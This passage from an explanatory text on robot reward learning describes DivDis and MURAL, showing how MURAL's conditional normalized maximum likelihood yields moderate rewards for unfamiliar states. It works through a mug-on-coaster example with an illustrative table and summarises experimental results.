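DivDis also needs unlabelled images that the competing features would label differently. A robot that practises on a white cloth and has never put the mug on the coaster can't provide any. The user could photograph the mug and the cloth in a few unusual combinations, but would again have to suspect the cloth first. Two heads may not be enough if there are many nuisance features, since both could use the wrong ones. In a simple problem with points on a plane, 20 heads covered the whole range of straight boundaries that fitted the examples, but images allow far more possibilities.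 Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on classification, so it is unknown how well the chosen head would work as a reward once a robot started exploiting its mistakes.

### Staying uncertain about unfamiliar states

Instead of training several classifiers in advance, MURAL, the extension of VICE by Li and colleagues, checks how easily one classifier could change its mind about a particular state. It adds the state to the training data as a success, fits the classifier and records the probability *a* that it now assigns to success. It then does the same with the state labelled as a failure and records the probability *b* that the classifier assigns to failure. The reward is

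r(*s*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

This procedure is called *conditional normalized maximum likelihood*. If the state resembles many failures, the classifier can't easily fit the label "success" to it, so *a* is small and *b* is large. If the state resembles nothing in the data, the classifier can fit either label, so both numbers are close to 1 and the reward is about 0.5.

The calculation is simple if the classifier treats every state separately. Suppose a state appears *G* times among the success examples and the robot has visited it *N* times. With one more success, the share of successes is *a* = (*G* + 1) / (*N* + *G* + 1). With one more failure instead, the share of failures is *b* = (*N* + 1) / (*N* + *G* + 1). The reward is therefore

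r(*s*) = (*G* + 1) / (*N* + *G* + 2)

The table applies this to the mug, with invented counts.

| State | Success photographs | Robot's visits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on coaster, blue cloth | 20 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Mug off coaster, white cloth | 0 | 98 | 0.01 |
| Mug on coaster, white cloth | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mug off coaster, blue cloth | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A classifier that relied on the cloth would confidently reject the third state and accept the fourth. MURAL gives both a moderate reward, which encourages the robot to try them.

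Fitting a neural network twice for every state would take far too long. Li and colleagues therefore use meta-learning, as FLO does, to prepare the network for quick refitting. They take *n* states from the data and create 2*n* practice problems, two for each state, with the state labelled a success in one and a failure in the other. A single step of gradient descent is then enough to estimate *a* or *b*, which makes the method several orders of magnitude faster.

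MURAL was tested on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three robot arm tasks, a maze for a four-legged robot, and a task in which a robotic hand moved an object. It often reached a higher success rate than VICE, and it did about as well as or better than a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance to the goal.

The success examples made this exploration more selective. In one maze, MURAL had visited only about 70 percent of the possible states by the end of training, because it concentrated on those that brought it closer to the examples. When the researchers removed the examples from MURAL's classifier and added the resulting reward to that of an ordinary success classifier, the agent did poorly.

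Li and colleagues ran another test that is especially relevant when a user's photographs are too similar. They built a maze with successful states on two sides but gave the agent examples from only one. VICE went only towards the examples, while MURAL also found the successful states on the other side.

MURAL's uncertainty doesn't reveal which feature the user meant, though. In the table, the two unfamiliar states (the mug on the coaster with a white cloth, and the mug off the coaster with a blue cloth) start with the same reward, and their rewards fall equally fast with repeated visits. A neural network may give one state a higher reward because it generalises from similar states, but which one depends on which feature is easier for the network to use.

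The experiments didn't test this kind of ambiguity either. The classifier received numerical states rather than images, and in the robotic hand task it received only the object's position, so the researchers had already removed the irrelevant features by hand.

Visiting an ambiguous state is still useful if someone then says whether the task is done. Singh and colleagues suggest measuring the classifier's uncertainty in order to ask fewer questions. With MURAL, a robot could seek out the mug on a white cloth because it is unsure whether that counts as success, and a single yes from the user would show that the cloth doesn't have to be blue.
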